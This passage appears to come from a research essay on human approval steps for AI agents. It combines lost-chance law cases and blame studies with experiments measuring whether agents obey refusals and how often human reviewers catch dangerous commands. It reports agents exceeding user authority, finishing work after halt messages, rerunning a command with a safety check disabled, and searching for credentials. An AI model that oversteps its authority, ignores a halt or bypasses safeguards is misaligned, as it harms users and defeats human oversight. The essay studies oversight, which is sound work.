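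The highest court in Massachusetts reached the opposite conclusion in *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor had failed to detect a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence. It valued the full loss from his death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. The court approved this method for medical malpractice and explained that juries should subtract any chance of survival that remained after the negligence.

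For an old table worth $10,000, this method would award the owner $6,000, because the approval cut the table's chance of surviving from 0.70 to 0.10. But if approvers pay only when a table is lost, 900 payments of $6,000 come to $5.4 million, while the 600 extra deletions cost $6 million. To cover the extra losses, each payment has to be $6,667, which is the table's value multiplied by the excess fraction, (a − d) / a. The difference in chance, a − d, would be the right fraction to charge if approvers paid after every approval, whether or not the table survived. The two fractions are equal only when the approval makes the loss certain.

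*Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Scientists could not establish which exposure had started the disease, and the House of Lords had already ruled that such a worker could sue any employer who had increased the risk. In *Barker* it held that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. If one employer had gone out of business without insurance, the victim or the family would lose that employer's share. Within three months, Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which reversed the decision for mesothelioma. A victim can now recover the whole sum from any responsible employer, which can then claim contributions from the others.

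For the old table, the agent's share is two thirds of the Shapley total, but the agent has no money. Under the *Barker* rule, the owner would get a third from the approver and would have to find a company that answers for the agent to recover the other two thirds. Under the Act's rule, the owner could recover everything from one responsible party, and the shares would matter only when that party settled up with the others. The Act's rule seems better for approvals because an argument about Shapley players wouldn't delay the owner's compensation. The *Barker* rule is also less necessary when an agent keeps a good log, because the log usually records which route the deletion took.

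### How people judge

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) tested whether people grade causes by what would have happened otherwise. In *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events*, they showed people clips of colliding billiard balls. The more certain people were that the result would have been different without the collision, the more strongly they agreed that the first ball had caused it. This favours grading a cause by its probability of necessity over a yes-or-no test. Causal ratings also differed sharply between paired clips in which the balls moved identically but the result would have differed if the collision had not happened, which is hard to explain if people consider only how the cause actually led to the result.

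*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) found that, in games where several players contribute to a team's result, people assigned more responsibility to a player when fewer changes would have made that player's contribution decisive, and when the player had seemed more important to the team's success beforehand. The first factor is close to Chockler and Halpern's measure. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) likewise reports that degrees of responsibility match the general pattern of people's allocations, but not the exact numbers.

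Moral judgements are less sensitive to whether the person could have prevented the result. In *Frankfurt and the Folk*, Miller and Feltz (2011) gave people stories like one where Sam shoots the mayor on his own, while a device that would have made him do it goes unused. Participants still considered such characters responsible and blameworthy. The difference in chance and the Shapley value, by contrast, would give an approver no share if the agent was certain to work around a refusal.

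People do care how likely the harm seemed beforehand. In *How Causal Structure, Causal Strength, and Foreseeability Affect Moral Judgments*, Engelmann and Waldmann (2022) ran three studies with more than 2,000 participants, in which an action accidentally caused harm either directly or through a longer chain of events. Participants judged the action more leniently when the chain was longer, mainly because they thought the harm was less likely and harder to foresee. When the harm was equally likely and equally foreseeable, the length of the chain made little difference. This suggests that an approver's blame will depend on a, and on whether the approver could have known it.

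In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people overseeing an AI system themselves. They had 274 participants monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility from 1 to 7.

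Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six (H = 98.87, p < 0.001 across the groups). Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six actions. The one-action group also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation.

The experiment varied the number of options, not the chance that the drone would crash anyway, so it doesn't directly test whether responsibility falls as d rises. But no participant could have prevented the final crash, so those with several options felt more responsible without having any more power. An approver with a Reject button that appears to work may feel the same, even if the agent gets around most refusals. An approver's sense of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that the approval step protects anything.

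The ratings also didn't look like shares of a fixed total. Participants with only one available action took less responsibility, but they didn't hold the AI system's developer more responsible than the other groups did. Ratings of the AI system differed significantly only between the one-action and six-action groups, and Faas and colleagues describe this as a difference in how much the ratings varied. These judgements fit measures that score each contributor separately better than they fit a Shapley division, which splits a fixed total, so a smaller share for one contributor means a larger share for others.

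## What agents do when approved and refused, and what approvers do

Measuring an approval's share requires values for a and d, and the old table's values, 0.90 and 0.30, are made up. In the experiments that come closest to measuring these chances, agents nearly always did what people approved and never did what people refused. Approvers did worse, with about six in seven letting a dangerous command through in one large test.

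### Refusals that held

Deng and colleagues wrote 100 cases for an agent that serves a shop's customers and can cancel orders or change addresses. They ran each case twice with each of three models: GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The two runs had the same history except that one contained an approval and the other a rejection. The researchers checked the shop's records rather than the agent's own account. The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved requests and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions.

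This comes close to measuring a and d directly, because the experimenters set the answers and counted the effects. No software blocked the rejected actions, so the zero reflects how the models responded to a refusal. A product that also blocks the rejected call would have a second safeguard. For requests like these, a is about 0.98 and d is close to zero, so the approver's answer almost entirely determines the outcome.

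An agent that never did anything would also have a perfect record on rejections, so the approved runs are an important check. To add mild pressure, Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six cases with an urgent delivery, an earlier consent that no longer applied, other useful work to continue, or a reminder of the business goal. The agents carried out all 72 approved actions and none of the 72 rejected ones.

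Pochampally obtained a similar result with twelve kinds of task and five families of models. A written policy told the agent to ask before taking a particular action, such as permanently deleting a draft report. When the agent asked, the experimenter sometimes refused. In 268 episodes with a refusal, no agent took the refused action.

Some of those episodes are weak evidence, however. Three of the twelve tasks involved sending messages, but the instructions left out the text to send. Even after an approval, agents in these tasks almost always asked another question instead of acting. This means a was also close to zero, so we can learn little about d from an agent's failure to send the message after a refusal. Pochampally corrected the instructions and repeated the approvals, but not the refusals.

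### What a count of zero allows

No failures in 300 refusals doesn't mean that d is zero. If the true failure rate were 1%, then 300 independent refusals would all hold about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A standard method puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, after n trials without a failure, at

3.84 / (n + 3.84).

This gives 3.84 / 303.84 = 1.3% for Deng and colleagues' three models together and 3.84 / 103.84 = 3.7% for each model alone. Pochampally's limits are 1.4% for all the models and 6.6% for a single family. For someone who uses only one of these models, that model's own limit is more relevant, because the pooled figure describes an average and one model could be worse than the others. At a 3.7% failure rate, 20 independent refusals would more likely than not include a failure.

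The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which Deng and colleagues explicitly do not claim. They used the same 100 cases for all three models, and Pochampally repeated the same twelve tasks. If refusals fail because of something in the situation, such as a spare password, repeating a situation that lacks it adds no information. In the extreme case where only the task mattered, Pochampally's 268 episodes would amount to twelve observations, and the upper limit would be 24%.

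The four faulty public workflows that Deng and colleagues found are an extreme case of this dependence. The faults are in the code, so d is about 1 for those four and about 0 for the other 55 in the comparison. The overall rate of 6.8% (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) is therefore the share of workflows that are faulty, not the chance that any given workflow will proceed after a refusal. Rejecting a single request as a test would usually show a workflow's owner whether it is faulty.

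Agents' failures cluster too, though less completely. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exceed the authority their users give them. It ran 30 tasks three times each with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software, making 720 pairs of task and combination. In 24.3% of those pairs, the agent exceeded its authority at least once. Across the paper's full set of tasks, agents did so in 19.2% of single runs. If that chance had applied independently to every run, about 47% of the pairs would have included a violation. Agents therefore seem to exceed their authority repeatedly in some situations and rarely in others.

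If an agent worked around a particular refusal one time in ten, running that case only once would miss the problem nine times out of ten. This could matter, because in Pochampally's repeated trials some models often gave different answers about whether to act or ask in the same scenario. When a written policy settled the question, repeated trials were consistent in 91.7% to 97.9% of cases, depending on the family. These figures cover only the decision to ask, and agents might be more or less consistent after a refusal.

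The most important limitation is that the tasks gave agents little reason to look for a workaround. A shop's tools offer few ways to cancel an order, and an agent can accept a customer's refusal and move on to the next request. An agent trying to free disk space still has to finish the job after a refusal, and it may have a command line with dozens of ways to delete a table. Testing more shop cases would make the estimates for shops more precise but would show little about how an agent freeing disk space responds to a refusal.

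### Agents that overstep without a refusal

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment has much higher failure rates, but it doesn't measure d. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. Over 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their authority 10.5% of the time with the best combination of model, effort and software, and 26.6% with the worst.

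The agents could choose to contact a simulated user, who refused anything outside the original instruction, but in 67% of runs they never did. Most of the violations therefore show agents acting without giving anyone the chance to refuse. This is a serious problem for an approver, but a different one from agents finding another way after being refused.

Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, software, effort and type of task. Part of it may exist because agents were more careful in the runs where they asked, so it doesn't show how much the user's answers helped.

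In 313 runs, the agent both contacted the user and exceeded its authority. In 214 of these, it asked its first question only after the first violation, too late for a refusal to prevent it. In the other 99, it asked something before the first violation. Some of those runs may contain real workarounds, but the counts don't distinguish questions about the forbidden action from questions about something else.

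One of their comparisons suggests that d could be higher outside the shop tests. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. The ordinary pressures included having a permitted procedure that was tedious and a forbidden one that was quick. A refusal can create the same situation by forbidding the easy way to finish a job.

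### Notices, late refusals and incidents

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, studied a request that agents could ignore. An agent connected to a server to check its disk space and saw a notice telling automated systems to leave. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, or 82.5% of trials across the four models. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, rarely engaged with the notice.

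The remaining 17.5% isn't an estimate of d for an approval step. The notice came from a server rather than the person who assigned the task, and the agent had not asked for permission. When the instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, which is arguably correct. The models are also much older than the ones Deng and colleagues tested.

The study is more useful for showing that an agent may ignore a refusal that arrives after it has started work. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials when they received a halt message partway through a routine server check. In half of those trials the message appeared in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the message in a command's output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. When Munirathinam had the surrounding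 software end the run as soon as the message appeared, all 120 runs stopped.

Software can also carry out an action after the person has withdrawn approval. In a banking test, Deng and colleagues approved a transfer, then withdrew the approval and authorised a different transfer. With each of the three models, the software made the original transfer in all four trials, because it acted on the stored approval before it processed the new message. Refusing at the outset may therefore be much more effective than approving and trying to stop the action later. The value of d should describe the kind of refusal the person would make.

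Developers' incident reports show that agents sometimes get around obstacles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose command failed a safety check, so it ran the command again with the check turned off. Another agent lacked the credentials it needed and searched the computer for others. These obstacles were technical failures, not a person's refusal. Such reports also collect the cases that went wrong without counting those in which agents stopped, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents get around obstacles.

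### Approved actions that don't happen

The value of *a* can also be below one for reasons that have little to do with the agent's judgement. In Deng and colleagues' seven unfinished cases, the agents confused two addresses, asked again about something the customer had already approved, or paused to mention a price difference. A larger set of 3,300 approvals had almost the same completion rate, 97.9%.

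A "yes" doesn't always answer the agent's question. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions from agents, and the agents acted in 182 of those cases. They acted in 117 of the 120 cases where they had asked only for permission, but in only a third of the cases where they had asked about timing, since "yes" doesn't tell an agent whether to act today or on Friday.

The software around an agent can fail to carry out an approved action. Deng and colleagues tested CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, in workflows that paused for an answer and then resumed. It recorded 672 approvals but carried out only 336 of the approved actions, because it failed to reschedule some steps after the pause. A repaired version completed all 672. If the approved actions had been table deletions, the fault would have halved the share carried out and saved many tables, but nobody should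 count that as control by the approver.

### How often approvers refuse

An approval step provides no protection if the approver always says yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier figure from the company. However, users reject 39% of the plans when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

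The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but plans may also give them more to disagree with. To find out whether reviewers notice danger, researchers have to show them requests known to be dangerous.

A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session, not from tracking the same people over time.

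Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer guarding a company's database, because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers out of habit, but the 13.6% detection rate may not hold for other reviewers.

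Anthropic's data from real use shows a difference in the same direction. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is harder to interpret because people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

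People refused far more often in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

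Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.7% of the unrequested ones. Those who saw only the actions an automated reviewer had passed on to them refused 53.9%. A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the software asked them about an unrequested action, they refused 33.2% of the time. Including the actions their rules blocked automatically, this group stopped 39.6% of the unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups.

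These refusal rates are much higher than 13.6%, but the two experiments asked people to do different things. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants answered at most 18 prompts. Many of the unrequested actions were harmless or welcome, so approving one was not always a mistake. Participants who reviewed everything approved a call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time. The study was a simulation, so it can't establish how people would protect their own money or messages. It does suggest that the wording and number of prompts could matter a great deal.

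Yan's participants reported feeling similarly and highly in control in all three groups, even though the group with standing rules stopped fewer unrequested actions. As with the people who supervised the simulated drone, feeling in control did not reliably indicate how much protection the arrangement provided.

### What having an approver changes

We can now combine the approver's behaviour with the agent's. Let r be the probability that the approver denies a request. If there is no approver and every request goes ahead, the chance of the outcome is a. With an approver, it is

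(1 − r)a + rd = a − r(a − d).

The approval step therefore lowers the chance by r(a − d). For the old table, with r = 0.136, this is

0.136 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.082,

or about 8 percentage points. Over a thousand requests, the approvers would save about 82 tables and lose about 818. If they had refused every request, they would have saved 600.

The next table applies other refusal rates to the same request. The last column shows the effect if engineers closed every workaround, which would reduce d to zero.

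| Reviewer | Chance of refusal | Reduction if d = 0.30 | Reduction if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 3 points | 5 points |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 0.136 | 8 points | 12 points |
| Yan's participants who reviewed every action | 0.597 | 36 points | 54 points |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 0.89 | 53 points | 80 points |

The table shows how much reviewers' attention matters, but it doesn't rank the reviewers, because their refusal rates come from different kinds of request. With reviewers who refuse 13.6% of the time, closing off every workaround adds only about 4 points of protection. Raising the refusal rate to 59.7% adds about 28 points, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Workarounds become the larger problem only once reviewers are fairly reliable.

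This calculation also separates the power to refuse from its use. The approver of the old table can give it a 0.70 chance of surviving by refusing, whether or not they read the request. But if people in that position refuse only 13.6% of the time, about 82% of such tables will still be lost. A company that reports only the 0.70 doesn't show how much its approval step achieves.

Multiplying an average refusal rate by an average value of a − d can give the wrong answer if reviewers refuse some kinds of request more than others. In the earlier mix of urgent and routine jobs, reviewers denied three quarters of the urgent requests and a quarter of the routine ones. If a is 0.90 throughout and d is 0.60 for urgent jobs and 0.20 for routine ones, the averages suggest a reduction of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The true reduction is

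0.50 × 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.20.

The protection is smaller because reviewers concentrated their refusals on the jobs where refusing helped least.

If the agent decides when to ask, we also have to multiply the approver's contribution by the chance that it asks. If it asked about the old table only a third of the time and otherwise went ahead, that contribution would fall from 8 points to less than 3. Pochampally found that models are less likely to ask when they carry out a task than when they judge a proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when carrying out the task. Software that stops every risky call avoids this problem but produces more prompts, which may make reviewers less attentive.

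Yan's participants who reviewed every action also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. A reviewer who refused everything would reach the full 60 points for the old table but would make the agent useless. A high refusal rate is therefore valuable only if the reviewer can tell good requests from bad ones.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies measured d for an agent like the one with the old table, which has a strong reason to continue and many ways to do so. Deng and colleagues came closest, but they tested pressure and repetition separately. Their 72 rejections under pressure came from single runs of six cases. They also ran 20 cases five times each with one model, without the same pressures, and again found that no rejected effect occurred.

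A better experiment would restart a saved agent many times with an approval and many times with a refusal, as in the simple test of chance-raising, but would give the agent stronger reasons to look for a workaround. A refusal would leave the job unfinished, with a deadline to meet or a full disk. The agent would have the same tools as in real use, and each run would last long enough for a slow workaround, such as a script scheduled for the weekend, to take effect.

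The researchers should record whether the table survived, using the same definition of loss for approvals and refusals. They should then use the log to identify whether the approved command, a repeated call, a workaround or something unrelated deleted it. The survival records would give a and d, and the log would show what the approval allowed to happen in each run and which failures engineers could fix.

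They would also need many different situations, with several refusals in each. Suppose d averages 0.05 and the researchers refuse ten times in every situation. If the agent fails 5% of the time in every situation, it will fail at least once in about 40% of them and all ten times in almost none. If it instead always fails in 5% of situations and never in the rest, the researchers will see ten failures in each of those situations and none in the others. An engineer could then look for a shared cause in the situations where the agent always fails.

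Human approvers should answer the same requests, mixed with enough routine ones to resemble a normal working day. Whatever an approver answers, the experimenters can copy the agent's state and run the agent in a safe environment after both an approval and a refusal. They would then know how often people refuse each request and how much a refusal would have helped, without combining testers' reactions to one set of commands with agents' behaviour on another.
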